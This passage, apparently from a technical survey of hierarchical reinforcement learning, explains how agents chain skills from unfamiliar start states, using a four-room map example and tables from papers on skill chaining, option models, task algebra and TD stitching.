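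Dependence between steps can also make a chain much less likely to succeed. In *Composing Complex Skills by Learning Transition Policies*, Lee, Sun and colleagues (2019) gave a simulated robot arm a skill for picking up a block, then had it try to pick up five blocks in a row. It picked up 0.99 blocks on average, with so little variation that nearly every run must have ended after exactly one block. If each attempt had independently had a 99% chance of success, with runs still ending at the first failure, the average would have been 4.85. The skill almost always worked from the pose it was trained in, but almost never from the pose the arm was in after picking up a block.

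The product formula remains correct in such cases because each factor is conditional on what came before, so success rates measured in isolation are the wrong values to use. To get a reliable figure, a researcher has to run the chain from the start in question and record how often each skill succeeds after the earlier ones have. That figure applies to a fixed plan. An agent that notices a failure and retries or changes its plan may do better.

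### Why a skill can be narrower than its initiation set

All of this depends on meaningful initiation sets, which many agents, including AgentOWL, lack. In *Robust Subtask Learning for Compositional Generalization*, Jothimurugan, Hsu and colleagues (2023) let each skill begin in any state where its subtask is not already complete. With sets this wide, almost every plan passes the feasibility test, so passing gives almost no information about whether a plan will succeed. The test becomes informative only if the formal set is replaced by the skill's region of competence, the states from which its trained policy actually reaches the goal.

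For a skill trained only from S, that region may cover little more than the routes it practised, however good its training score.

Jothimurugan and colleagues illustrate the problem with a small racing car that drives on tracks built from five kinds of segment (straight, left, right, sharp left and sharp right), with one skill for each. If training rewards a skill only for reaching the end of its segment, the car may arrive there at a speed or angle from which the next skill has never started, or even close to a wall and facing it. More practice would help the next skill with an unfamiliar angle, but much less with the wall, because by then there may be no good way to continue.

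A new start can cause this kind of failure in the second skill even when the first succeeds. If the car starts halfway along a straight at high speed, the skill for straights may still reach the end of the segment, but the car then enters a sharp right faster than it ever did in training and crashes.

Researchers can repair a bad hand-off by enlarging the region where the next skill works, changing where the previous skill ends, or putting another skill between them. The methods below differ mainly in which of these they do.

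### Building the chain backwards

Skill chaining makes the hand-offs fit by choosing each skill's goal to suit the skill that will follow it. Bagaria and Konidaris (2020), in *Option Discovery Using Deep Skill Chaining*, combined the idea with deep neural networks. The agent works backwards from the goal:

1. Learn a skill that reaches the goal of the task, along with the set of states from which it succeeds.
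2. Learn a second skill whose goal is to enter that set.
3. Learn a third skill whose goal is to enter the second skill's set, and so on.
4. Stop when some skill's initiation set contains the start.

If the learned sets are accurate, every hand-off satisfies the chaining condition. If one set is too large, the skill before it may stop in a state from which the next skill fails. Because each set serves as the target for another skill, errors can spread back along the chain.

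The stopping rule determines how much this helps with new starts. On the four-room map, a chain built backwards from G through e and n would cover at least part of the rooms along that route, and would stop growing when it reached S. N is in one of those rooms, so there is a fair chance that some skill covers it. M's room is off the route, so the agent has no reason to build a skill for it. If some training episodes began at M, the chain would have to grow until it covered M too, but then M would no longer be a new start.

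### Learning where each skill works

*Effectively Learning Initiation Sets in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Bagaria, Abbatematteo et al., 2023) defines a skill's initiation set as the states from which the skill's probability of reaching its goal exceeds a threshold T. If the skill is frozen, this set is easy to learn by running the skill from many states and training a classifier on the successes and failures.

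Training a classifier to predict a skill's initiation set, the states from which it can succeed, is harder while the skill is still improving. A failure from early in training stays in the data after the skill has learned to succeed from that state. Once the classifier excludes a state, the agent also stops calling the skill there, so the skill gets no practice from that state and it stays excluded. Initiation sets learned this way tend to shrink, even as the skill gets better.

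Their method has three parts:

- A value function V(s) estimates the probability that the current version of the skill will succeed from s. Each estimate builds on the estimate for the next state, much as in Q-learning. A failed attempt can therefore still lend credit to states that it shared with a successful one.
- A classifier learns from past attempts, with weights that depend on V. A past success at s has weight V(s), and a past failure has weight 1 − V(s). Once V(s) has risen to 0.9, an old failure there counts for only 0.1.
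- A bonus keeps states in the set if the agent has rarely tried the skill there, or if its estimated success rate there is changing. This gives the skill a chance to improve at the edges of its range.

In the experiment, a simulated robot arm had to open a door, flip a lever or move a slider. Each task had 250 possible starting configurations of the arm, with five arm poses for each of 50 grips on the object. The door was easy because most grips worked, and an agent that chose its starting configuration at random was competitive. Few grips worked for the lever and the slider, and on those tasks only the weighted classifier consistently produced a skill with a success rate above 50% over four random seeds.

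In these experiments, the agent chose its own starts, because the simulator began each episode by placing the arm in a configuration drawn from the learned initiation set. The result therefore shows that the agent learned to find good starting configurations and to act well from them, but an agent that has to begin wherever the experimenter puts it can't choose its start.

The same paper added its method to deep skill chaining and tested it in a maze, with a simulated ant-like robot whose state has 30 dimensions. The existing version of deep skill chaining had earlier solved the maze with initiation sets based only on the robot's location, but it failed when it had to learn them over the full state. With the new initiation sets, the agent solved the maze quickly and reliably over five seeds. This is good evidence that better initiation sets make better chains, but it doesn't test a new start.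 Training episodes began at random open locations throughout the maze, so the agent had probably practised from all over it before the test episodes, which all began in one corner.

The threshold also matters more in a chain than for a single skill. In the experiments that measured initiation sets directly, T was 0.5. If successes were independent, a chain of five skills that each barely cleared that threshold would succeed about 3% of the time. To distinguish this chain from one that nearly always works, a planner has to use the success probabilities instead of treating each initiation set as a yes-or-no condition.

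With frozen skills, an accurate initiation set stops the agent from wasting time on skills that will fail, but it doesn't make any skill work from more places. At M it would rule out all five skills, which would show that the agent needs something new. The estimates may not stay accurate at an unfamiliar start, since Witty and colleagues found their Amidar agent most overconfident in such states. The bonus would make this worse if it stayed on during the test, because it favours states where the agent has little experience.

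### Adding a transition policy between skills

Lee and colleagues left the original skills unchanged and trained a short transition policy to run before each one. This policy takes the agent from wherever the last skill ended to a state from which the next skill will work. Each skill uses the same transition policy whichever skill came before it.

Success of the next skill is a sparse signal to learn from, as the transition policy may try many movements before one of them happens to work. The researchers therefore trained a second network, the proximity predictor, to judge how close a state is to a good starting state for the next skill. Training alternates between the two:

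1. A skill ends, and the transition policy for the next skill takes control.
2. The next skill runs, and either succeeds or fails.
3. If it succeeds, the states that the transition policy passed through go into a success buffer. A state k steps before the hand-off gets the label δᵏ, where δ is slightly below 1, so the last state gets a label of 1. If it fails, the states go into a failure buffer with the label 0.
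4. The proximity predictor trains on both buffers.
5. The transition policy trains with a reward for every step that increases the predicted proximity.

If the transition policy reaches a state that the predictor wrongly rates highly, the next skill fails. The state then enters the failure buffer, and the predictor's rating of it falls.

The table gives the average number of subtasks completed over 50 runs with three random seeds. A perfect score is 5 for picking up and for catching, and 1 for serving, in which the arm tosses an object and then hits it at a target. In the last three tasks, a simulated two-legged walker changes direction, jumps over hurdles, or gets through a course where it also has to crawl.

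| Task | No transition policy | Transition policy trained on success alone | Transition policy trained with proximity reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated picking up | 0.99 | 0.99 | 4.84 |
| Repeated catching | 1.00 | 4.87 | 4.97 |
| Serving | 0.11 | 0.05 | 0.92 |
| Patrol | 1.02 | 1.69 | 3.33 |
| Hurdles | 0.49 | 1.73 | 3.14 |
| Obstacle course | 0.72 | 1.08 | 1.90 |

In the picking task, the final score of 4.84 is almost exactly what five independent attempts at 99% would give, so nearly all of the earlier loss came from the hand-offs rather than the skill itself. For serving, Lee and colleagues take the original success rate of 11% to mean that hitting works from only 11% of the states in which tossing ends. Catching improved even with the simple success signal. They suggest this is because the catching skill works from a wider range of states, so random movement finds one more easily.

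The walker's results are less impressive. On the obstacle course the average rose only from 0.72 to 1.90, so most runs still ended early. The method also relies on random exploration to find the first successful transition, and it can't help if the previous skill leaves the agent in a state it can't recover from.

The agent practised the hand-offs of each task before its final evaluation, so these results are not strictly zero-shot. In principle, a transition policy could also help at a new start, because the agent runs one before the first skill too. The policy would have to generalise, though, because it learned mostly from states in which other skills end.

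### Training each skill for the worst next skill

Jothimurugan and colleagues want one set of skills that works in any order, so they treat training as a game against an adversary that chooses the next subtask. When the racing car finishes a segment, the adversary picks the next segment that the car will handle worst from its current position, speed and angle.

The adversary doesn't need a policy of its own, because the agent's value estimates already indicate which segment would be worst. While the car is still inside segment σ, the learning target for its last action is the usual one:

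r + γ V(s′, σ)

Here V(s′, σ) is the estimated value of being in state s′ with segment σ to complete. When the action finishes the segment, the target becomes

r + γ min V(s″, σ′)

where the minimum is over all the segments σ′ that could come next, and s″ is the car's state measured relative to the new segment. A skill that finishes facing a wall gets a low target even though it completed its segment, because at least one next segment would go badly from there. The car learns to finish facing straight ahead. During training, the next segment is usually the one with the lowest estimated value and occasionally a random one, so the skills also get practice from one another's end states.

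The researchers tested the method in two environments. In the first, a robot passes through up to five identical rooms with obstacles, leaving each by the left, right or upper exit, so five rooms allow 243 sequences. In the second, a car drives up to 25 track segments in a row. To finish all 25 in 90% of attempts, it would need to complete each segment about 99.6% of the time. The researchers chose the test sequences either at random or by searching for the one most likely to cause a failure. They averaged the results over ten runs for the rooms and five for the car. In both environments, the two versions of their algorithm completed more subtasks than any of the four alternatives.

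One of those alternatives trained each skill from the states in which the other skills ended, but rewarded it only for completing its own subtask. This widened the skills' starting states without changing where they finished, and the robot still could not complete long sequences. In the rooms, for example, it sometimes left through the left half of an exit, which made the next room's right-hand exit hard to reach. The skills here also had to learn to finish in places from which the next skill could succeed.

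The adversary chooses the order of the subtasks but not the starting state. Worst-case training should therefore help with a new start if that start resembles a state where some skill might end, such as the beginning of a track segment at an odd angle. It offers no particular help with a start that no sequence of skills would produce. The set of subtasks is also fixed in advance, so a sixth kind of segment would need a new skill and probably more training for the other five.

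### Returning to a known start

The methods above mostly improve the connections between skills. At M, the agent never reaches a connection, because none of its five skills works there. It could train an existing skill to work from M too. It could also learn a return skill that ends at S or another state where the old skills are known to work, as AgentOWL did in Private Eye.

If a return skill always takes the agent from M to S, any plan that is feasible from S becomes feasible from M when the agent runs the return skill first. This can take much less training than widening, which would mean training several old skills separately from M instead of learning one new skill. Because that one skill makes all the old goals reachable, success on many goals from M is evidence of only one new ability.

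The detour also reduces the agent's discounted reward. On the four-room map, the agent takes 12 steps from M to S and 22 more to G, 34 in total, while the shortest route from M to G takes 18. With a discount factor of 0.9, the reward is worth about 0.03 at the first step on the long route and 0.17 on the short one. If the skill for doorway n also works from doorway w, ending the return skill at w shortens the route to 26 steps. A test that counts only whether the agent reached the goal would give all three routes the same score.

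If the return skill works 95% of the time and the old chain succeeds 77% of the time from the old start, S, the combined plan should succeed about 73% of the time. That estimate holds only if the return skill restores everything the old skills depend on. In a video game, for example, the agent may get back to the right spot on the screen after using up a key or letting an enemy move, and the old skills may then fail. In some environments the agent cannot get back at all, so it needs skills that work where it is.

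## How does an agent choose a chain of skills it has never practised?

An agent that starts at N on the four-room map can reach the goal by running its skill for doorway e and then its skill for the goal, but it has never run that chain from N. To succeed on its first attempt, it has to find the chain using only what it learned in training. Trying all 25 ordered pairs of skills until one succeeded would give it new data from the test start. Instead, it can predict where each skill will end and search through the predictions, follow a selector trained on other tasks, or combine the value functions of its skills.

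### Planning with option models

An option model makes two predictions about running option o from state s. One is the expected reward while the option runs, with later rewards discounted as usual:

R(s, o) = E[ r₁ + γr₂ + … + γᵏ⁻¹rₖ ]

where k is the number of steps the option takes. The other is the discounted end-state prediction:

P(s′ | s, o) = Σₖ γᵏ × Pr(o ends in s′ after exactly k steps)

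Multiplying by γᵏ includes the option's duration in the prediction, so the entries for one option add up to less than 1. If a doorway skill always takes six steps and γ is 0.9, its entry for the doorway is 0.9⁶, or about 0.53, and its other entries are zero. *Compositional Planning Using Optimal Option Models* (2012) represents each model as a matrix of end-state predictions and a list of expected rewards, one for each starting state.

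If the agent always chooses the best option, the value of each state satisfies a Bellman equation:

V(s) = maxₒ [ R(s, o) + Σ P(s′ | s, o) V(s′) ]

where the sum is over all end states s′. Value iteration solves it by setting every value to zero and then recalculating the right-hand side for all states, over and over. The first round finds the best single option from each state, the second finds the best chain of up to two, and so on.

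For N, the calculation is short enough to do by hand. Assume that the models are accurate and that a skill that fails ends the attempt with no reward. The relevant predictions are:

| Skill and where it begins | Expected reward | Discounted end-state prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Goal skill from N | 0 | 0, because it fails |
| Doorway skill e from N | 0 | 0.53 for doorway e |
| Goal skill from doorway e | 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59 | 0, because the episode ends at G |

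In the first round, doorway e gets a value of 0.59. The value of N stays at zero because no single skill earns a reward from there. In the second round, the doorway skill at N is worth 0 + 0.53 × 0.59, or about 0.31, and the goal skill is still worth 0, so the agent runs the doorway skill first. All five skills fail at M, so every entry there is zero, and the value of M stays at zero however many rounds the planner runs.

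The agent can learn the third row of the table in ordinary training, because doorway e is on the goal skill's usual route. The first two rows are predictions about the new start, and the plan depends on them.

*Learning Abstract World Models for Value-preserving Planning with Options* (Rodriguez-Sanchez and Konidaris, 2024) uses a simpler model that predicts an option's end state and average duration separately. Using the average duration slightly undervalues options whose duration varies. For example, with a discount factor of 0.9 per step, an option that takes two steps half the time and ten steps otherwise has a true average discount of 0.58, but discounting by its average duration of six steps gives 0.53.

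### What model errors do to a plan

A planner can tolerate errors in its estimates as long as it still ranks the best option first. Suppose the agent's model estimates that the goal skill has a 60% chance of reaching G from N in twelve steps, and that the doorway skill has a 70% chance of reaching e. The true chances are zero and 100%, but the estimated values are 0.19 and 0.22, so the agent still correctly picks the doorway skill. If the estimate for the goal skill rises to 80%, its estimated value becomes 0.25, and the agent picks the goal skill, which fails.

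Because the planner takes a maximum, it tends to select whichever skill the model overestimates most. This is a particular risk at new starting states, where the agent's estimates may be too high, as they were in Amidar.

Replanning after each skill helps when a skill ends somewhere unexpected, because the agent can choose the next one from the state it is actually in. *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (2026) contrasts this with replaying a fixed order of skills, which may no longer apply once conditions have changed. The robot in *Jointly Learning Predicates and Actions Enables Zero-Shot Skill Composition* replanned around a closed door, but it needs a symbolic description of its starting state and of what each skill requires and changes. If that description is wrong at a new start, the first plan will be wrong too. Replanning also can't help an agent whose first skill leaves it stuck.

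Skills that don't suit the task can slow planning even when their models are accurate. In *Reward-Respecting Subtasks for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Sutton, Machado and colleagues (2022) put an agent in a two-room grid where it lost 1 point for each step in part of the first room. They gave the planner accurate models of the four moves and of one skill for reaching the doorway between the rooms. A skill that went around the penalty area made planning much faster. A skill that took the shortest path through it made planning slower than using the four moves alone, although the planner eventually found the best route in every case.

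### Planning with frozen policies

Farebrother, Pirotta and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Planning with Jumpy World Models*, provide some of the best recent evidence that planning can get more out of frozen policies. They trained goal-conditioned policies on fixed datasets from two simulated settings, an ant-like robot in a maze and a robot arm that moves cubes. They also trained a model to predict which states the agent would visit if it followed a given policy for a given length of time. At test time, the agent works as follows:

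1. It samples 256 sequences of subgoals in the maze, or 1,024 with the cubes.
2. For each sequence, it predicts the states it would reach by pursuing the subgoals in turn.
3. It scores the sequence by the rewards in those predicted states.
4. It starts on the best sequence and replans along the way.

The policies and the model get no further training for the test tasks. The table shows average success rates over three seeds on the largest maze and on the tasks with four cubes.

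| How the policy was trained | Maze, policy alone | Maze, with planning | Cubes, policy alone | Cubes, with planning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive RL | 16% | 29% | 0% | 39% |
| One-step RL | 0% | 2% | 1% | 60% |
| Behaviour cloning | 0% | 3% | 0% | 76% |
| TD3 | 0% | 1% | 0% | 57% |
| Hierarchical behaviour cloning | 42% | 79% | 24% | 67% |

With the cubes, policies that almost never succeeded alone did well once a planner put them in sequence. The behaviour-cloning policy ranked last on its own but first with the planner, so a policy's own success rate on a long task is a poor guide to how useful it will be in a chain. In the maze, planning helped the two policies that already had some success but barely helped the other three, which may have been too unreliable even over short distances for any sequence to work.

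Some of the model's predicted paths went through walls. An extra training objective made this less common, and for one policy in the largest maze it cut prediction error by 28%. But across the tasks it improved planning success by only about 5% in relative terms. Farebrother and colleagues explain that the planner uses predictions only 50 to 100 steps ahead for each policy, and that the model without the extra objective was already accurate enough at that range to rank the choices correctly.

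### When can a model leave out part of the state?

A model that predicts every pixel or joint angle wastes effort on details that don't affect the plan. An abstract world model predicts only selected features, as AgentOWL's does, but it may leave out something that matters. Rodriguez-Sanchez and Konidaris worked out when this is safe. Let φ(s) be the features that the model keeps from state s. They call φ dynamics-preserving if, for every option o and every reachable state s,

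T(s′ | s, o) = T(s′ | φ(s), o) and Pr(o can begin | s) = Pr(o can begin | φ(s))

where T gives the probability of ending in s′. In other words, the selected features must contain everything needed to predict where each option will end and whether it can begin.

They proved that simulated sequences of options match real ones in distribution if and only if φ has this property. The value of a plan in the abstract model then equals its average true value over the real states that the abstract state represents. They also showed that a finite set of abstract states is enough if and only if the options meet the strong subgoal condition, which means that where an option ends doesn't depend on where it began.

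The restriction to reachable states matters for new starts. If the door at e is always open in training, a model that keeps only the agent's position satisfies the definition. When a test episode begins at N with that door locked, the planner still values the chain at 0.31, although its true value is zero. The theorem doesn't apply, because the agent could never have reached a state with the door locked.

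Learned models are only approximately right, so the same paper also bounds the resulting error in value:

error ≤ ( √ε_R + γ V_max √ε_T ) / (1 − γ)

Here ε_R and ε_T limit the squared errors in the predicted rewards and end states, and V_max is the largest possible value. The bound is loose. With γ = 0.9, V_max = 1 and perfect reward predictions, a model that puts 2.5% of the end-state probability in the wrong place has √ε_T = 0.05. The bound then allows an error of 0.45, which is more than the whole value of the chain from N. The bound also requires small errors in every state it covers, whereas training reduces the average error over the states in the data. A start that is missing from the data could have a much larger error.

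The experiments used a pinball maze that the agent saw as an image, and a simulated ant in a maze. The options moved the ball or the ant a fixed distance in a chosen direction. The learned features kept the ball's position but mostly dropped its velocity, and kept the ant's position and orientation but mostly dropped its joint angles. For each new goal, the agent practised choosing options inside the model. In pinball, it did about as well over eight goals as an agent that practised in the real environment. With the ant, it learned faster over nine goals than DreamerV2 and DreamerV3, whose models predict one primitive action at a time.

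The agent reused a model efficiently, but this was not strictly zero-shot, because the agent also collected real data to learn where each new goal's reward was. The results are averages over goals and do not isolate the effect of a new starting state.

### Deep skill graphs

If every skill ends in a recognisable set of states, the agent can treat those sets as the nodes of a graph and its skills as the edges. *Intrinsically Motivated Discovery of Temporally Abstract Graph-based Models of the World* (Bagaria, de Mello Koch and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that builds such a graph from images. Each edge's weight is the estimated probability that the skill will reach the node the edge leads to from the agent's current node. An extra node represents failure, and the agent uses value iteration over the graph to choose which skill to run at each node.

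The agent expands the graph during training. It picks a node from which it expects to find unfamiliar states, plans a route there with its existing skills, and explores from there. If the most unfamiliar state it finds is novel enough, that state becomes a new node, and the agent starts learning a skill to reach it. It also gives little-used edges a temporary bonus, so that it practises them.

In Visual Pinball, the agent trained for 50 million frames on getting the ball to one large red target. The researchers then tested it on 10,000 randomly chosen goals, each given as an image of the ball in the desired place, with a budget of 10 million frames, enough for one full-length attempt at each goal. For each goal, the agent picked the node from which it seemed most likely to reach the goal, planned a route to that node, and used its goal-conditioned policy to get from there to the goal.

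The graph-building agent outperformed one that used hindsight experience replay, a method that learns from failed attempts by treating the states they reached as the goals. Both agents had the same amount of training, and the researchers averaged the results over five runs. But the graph-building agent had also explored more of the maze, and the other agent failed on goals far from the start, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from planning at test time and how much from wider experience.

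The example solutions in the paper all begin from the same place, so they are evidence only about new goals. When the agent's current state doesn't belong to any node, it heads for the node it estimates it is most likely to reach, and this rule would also apply at a new start. On the four-room map, N is not a node, so the agent would head for doorway e if its estimates at N were accurate. However, the rule doesn't depend on the goal, so it could send the agent the wrong way if a different doorway were easier to reach.

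### A selector that follows instructions

An agent can also train a high-level policy to choose skills, though the policy may not generalise to new chains. *Zero-Shot Task Generalization with Multi-Task Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Oh, Singh and colleagues, 2017) was an influential early test of this idea in a 3D world based on Minecraft. The agent had to carry out a list of instructions, such as "visit the cat" and "pick up two pigs", in order. It trained on lists of four instructions and was then tested on lists of 20.

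The agent first learned its skills, using a single network for every combination of a verb and an object. The researchers trained the network to represent these combinations by analogy, so that the difference between visiting and picking up was the same for a pig as for a cat. This raised the agent's success rate on combinations it had never practised from 35% to 99.5%.

The researchers then froze the skills and trained a meta-controller to choose among them. The controller keeps a pointer to its place in the list of instructions. At each step, it either continues with the current skill or updates the pointer and selects a skill again. It can therefore interrupt a skill to collect a bonus that appears nearby, then return to the instruction it was working on.

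| Agent | 4 instructions, as in training | 20 familiar instructions | 20 instructions, some new |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learns when to switch skills | 95% | 75% | 56% |
| Switches only when a skill ends | 31% | 0% | 0% |
| Flat agent | 1% | 0% | 0% |

An attempt counted as a success only if the agent completed the whole list. If the agent made mistakes at the same rate throughout, a 95% success rate on lists of four would become about 77% (0.95⁵) on lists of 20. The actual rate was close to that, at 75%, so the greater length seems to have caused little additional trouble. New instructions caused more, with the agent completing 14 out of 20 on average, compared with 18 when all were familiar. The flat agent had already failed in training, so its zeros at test time are little evidence about generalisation.

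The test measured how well the agent carried out longer, unfamiliar lists of subtasks. Someone had to supply the subtasks in the right order, so the agent did not have to work out a chain from a goal. The world's layout changed in every episode, in both training and testing, so the agent was already used to varied starts.

An agent can also fail after choosing the right order of skills. *LLM-guided Planar Loco-Manipulation for Quadruped Robots* (2026) describes a four-legged robot that had to move one object, walk, and then move another. A Transformer network trained to select skills and their target positions produced the intended order in all 30 attempts at an altered task, but the robot completed none of them. An evaluation of the order alone would have missed this failure. The position the network chose for the walking skill resembled one from a training task.

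### Combining value functions

The methods described so far run one skill after another. With value functions, an agent can instead combine skills to pursue a mixture of goals at once, such as walking while holding an object.

Barreto, Borsa and colleagues (2021), in *The Option Keyboard*, associate each skill with its own reward signal, which they call a cumulant. For every skill, the agent learns the value of each action under its own cumulant and under those of all the other skills. Suppose a new task's reward is a weighted sum of the cumulants, with weights w₁ to w_d. The value of following skill j in the new task is then the same weighted sum of values the agent already has:

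Q_w(s, a; j) = w₁Q₁(s, a; j) + … + w_dQ_d(s, a; j)

Generalised policy improvement (GPI) uses these values to choose, in each state, the action with the highest value under any of the agent's skills. If the values are accurate, the resulting policy does at least as well as every individual skill from every state, and often better. A negative weight makes the agent avoid something, so it can, for example, walk without picking anything up.

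GPI would not solve the problem at N. It estimates each skill's value as if the agent followed that skill for the rest of the episode. From N, the goal skill fails and each doorway skill at best stops at a doorway, so all five have a value of zero for reaching G. The guarantee still holds, but it only ensures a value of at least zero. The planner finds a value of 0.31 with the same skills because it accounts for what the agent can do after reaching e.

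Farebrother and colleagues compared planning over sequences with GPI, using the same frozen policies and predictive model for both. On long tasks, planning over sequences improved on GPI by 89% in relative terms. It also beat planning over primitive actions by 201%, so planning a sequence and making choices that last longer than a single action both seem to have mattered.

The Option Keyboard makes chaining possible by adding a "stop" action to GPI. A second policy, called the player, chooses a set of weights, and GPI acts on them until it selects "stop". The player then chooses new weights. Creating a combined option requires no training, but the player has to learn which combinations to use in each task.

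In one experiment, Barreto and colleagues gave a simulated four-legged robot options for moving in three directions and rewarded it for reaching a target whose location kept changing. Agents that could combine the options did better than one that could only alternate among the original three. Agents with more combinations to choose from took longer to learn but performed better in the end. In another task, an agent had to keep two nutrients within set limits by choosing what to eat. Combining options helped there even when the two original options weren't useful by themselves.

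The keyboard also needs a suitable set of basic options. In earlier experiments, researchers designed these options by hand. *Temporal Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning with the Successor Representation* (2021) shows how an agent can discover them from its own experience. The player still has to be trained in either case, so an agent that starts at N on a new task must get both the right weights and the right values from its earlier experience.

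### Boolean task algebra

*A Boolean Task Algebra For Reinforcement Learning* (Nangue Tasse, James and Rosman, 2020) gives conditions under which an agent can combine goals with "and", "or" and "not" and act optimally without further training. The tasks must share the same states, actions and deterministic transitions, and their rewards may differ only at the goals. For the full algebra, each goal must also have one of two rewards, one for desired goals and the other for undesired goals.

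Ordinary value functions don't contain enough information to choose a combination of skills the agent has never practised. Suppose an agent at G on the four-room map has learned one task that rewards the centres of the two top rooms and another that rewards the centres of the two left rooms. The nearest top goal is in the top-right room, and the nearest left goal is in the bottom-left room. The agent can't work out from either value how to reach the top-left room, the only one that satisfies both tasks.

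The agent therefore learns an extended value function, Q(s, g, a), with a separate value for every goal g. During training it receives a large penalty if it stops at a different goal from g. The rules for combining two tasks, A and B, are then simple:

- A or B: max(Q_A, Q_B)
- A and B: min(Q_A, Q_B)
- not A: Q_all + Q_none − Q_A

Q_all is the extended value function for a task that rewards every goal, and Q_none is the one for a task that rewards none.

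In this example, the agent starts at N and receives a reward of −0.1 for each step, 2 for stopping at a desired goal and −0.1 for stopping at an undesired one, with no discounting. The table gives the value of taking the best route from N to each room's centre.

| Room | Steps from N | Top | Left | Top or left | Top and left | Not left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 14 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | −1.5 |
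| Top right | 4 | 1.6 | −0.5 | 1.6 | −0.5 | 1.6 |
| Bottom left | 18 | −1.9 | 0.2 | 0.2 | −1.9 | −1.9 |
| Bottom right | 8 | −0.9 | −0.9 | −0.9 | −0.9 | 1.2 |

The agent goes to the room with the highest value in the relevant column. For "top or left" this is the top-right room, and for "top and left" it is the top-left room. Negating the "top or left" column gives "neither top nor left", for which the bottom-right room has the highest value (1.2), although neither original task rewarded that room. Two base tasks are enough for 16 combinations on this map, and K base tasks allow up to 2 to the power 2ᴷ combinations.

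Nangue Tasse and colleagues confirmed that the combined policies were optimal in their own four-room grid. They report that policies remained optimal or nearly optimal even when moves were partly random and rewards varied more freely. In a video game, an agent that had learned to collect blue objects and to collect squares could immediately collect blue squares, or objects that were blue or square but not both. The researchers tested it from random positions across 1,000 episodes, but the task already included collecting objects from any position.

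The numbers in the table depend on accurate values at N. If the agent had never explored that corner, its estimates could be wrong for every goal, and the estimates for the combined task would then be wrong too. Taking the maximum favours overestimates, and negation turns an overestimate for the original task into an underestimate for its opposite. Boolean composition can therefore create many new goals from the same experience, but it doesn't add information about an unfamiliar start.

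### What each method would need at N

These experiments mostly tested new goals or instructions, and none of their main results compares familiar starting states with held-out ones. The last column of the table therefore shows each method applied to the four-room example.

| Method | What the agent gets at test time | What was mainly new in the experiments | What it would need at N |
|---|---|---|---|
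| Planning with option models | The goal or reward | Goals | Accurate predictions for its skills from N |
| Skill graph | An image of the goal | Goals | An accurate estimate of which node it can reach |
| Meta-controller | The instructions in order | Longer lists and new instructions | An instruction to go to e before G |
| GPI | The weights that define the reward | Reward combinations | A single skill that already reaches G from N |
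| Option Keyboard | The task reward, used to train the player | Combined options | A player that chooses the right weights at N |
| Boolean task algebra | A logical formula for the task | Goals | Accurate values from N for every relevant goal |

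## Can agents without options recombine what they have learned?

A flat agent has no skills to chain, but it may still reach G from N on the four-room map. Suppose it walked from N to doorway e in one episode without reaching G, and from e to G in another. Together, the two episodes contain a complete route. Joining them would be stitching, which means combining pieces of separate experience to solve a start-goal pair that never occurred together in training. If flat agents can do this, a hierarchical agent's success from a new start may have nothing to do with its hierarchy.

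### How temporal-difference learning joins two episodes

For a worked example, reduce the map to three states, N, e and G, and treat the walk between neighbouring states as a single step. The discount factor is 0.9 and every Q-value begins at zero. The learning rate α is 1, so each update replaces the old estimate completely. The agent has stored two episodes:

- N → e → N, which ended with no reward;
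- e → G, which ended with a reward of 1.

Monte Carlo learning sets the value of an action to the discounted reward the agent collected in the rest of the episode. Stepping from N to e gets a value of 0, because the agent collected nothing afterwards, and stepping from e to G gets a value of 1. Replaying the episodes never changes these values, so the agent learns no preference for stepping from N to e.

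Temporal-difference (TD) learning, which includes Q-learning, uses an estimate of the next state's value instead. Once the agent has learned that stepping from e to G is worth 1, it can replay the step from N to e and compute a new target:

0 + 0.9 × max(0, 1) = 0.9

The 0 inside the brackets is the value of turning back at e, and the 1 is the value of going on to G. An agent that follows these values walks from N to e to G, although it never did so in training. Some TD methods average over the actions the agent took at e instead of taking the best one, and they would value the step from N to e at 0.45, which is still above zero.

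The replay buffer matters here because an agent that processed each episode once, in the order above, would have updated N while e still had a value of zero. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) also notes that a Monte Carlo target requires the whole episode, while a TD target is available after every step.

The calculation also depends on both episodes passing through e. Cheikhi and Russo (2023) studied this dependence in chains with a finite number of states in *On the Statistical Benefits of Temporal Difference Learning*. They proved that the amount by which TD reduces the error of value estimates is determined by a single coefficient, which measures how far TD can pool different trajectories. They give simple examples in which the benefit is enormous and others in which it vanishes.

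### Why imitation alone does not stitch

Many agents learn from recorded trajectories by supervised learning. Each recorded action is paired with a state that came later in the same trajectory, and the agent learns to output that action when given that state as the goal. Decision Transformer does this with a transformer network that reads the recent history, and RvS with a simpler fully connected network. In *Closing the Gap between TD Learning and Supervised Learning*, Ghugare, Geist and colleagues (2024) argue that there is no reason to expect such agents to stitch, however much data they have.

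Their argument starts with recorded data, which often comes from several policies. One policy might go from N to e and back, and another from e to G. A single blended policy would choose its action in each state in the same proportions as the data. Over the long run, it would visit every state as often as the original policies did between them. But at e it can switch from following the first policy's route to following the second's, so it would sometimes go all the way from N to G.

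Ghugare and colleagues compare an agent's performance on the start-goal pairs that the blended policy would produce with its performance on pairs from the original policies. They call success on the blended pairs combinatorial generalisation. The pair N and G occurs only under the blended policy, so collecting more data from the original policies will never add it. The usual guarantees of supervised learning don't apply either, because they require the training and test examples to come from the same distribution.

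To test this, the researchers first had to replace the mazes in D4RL, a popular collection of datasets. Those mazes were meant to test stitching, but most of the test pairs already appeared in the training data. In the new datasets, each policy stayed in its own region of a maze, and the agent had to travel between regions during testing. Decision Transformer and RvS performed poorly. Training Decision Transformer on ten times as much data barely helped, and adding layers made no difference.

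Changing the training goals worked better. The researchers found a state in the data near the original goal, then used a later state from the same trajectory as the new goal. In the three-state example, this would relabel the step from N to e with the goal G. The change improved both agents on five of the six mazes where the agents observed the state directly, and it also helped on most of the image-based tasks. In one of those, each recorded policy had collected one of two keys, and the agent had to collect both in the test. The method needs a sensible measure of distance between states, which may be hard to find for images.

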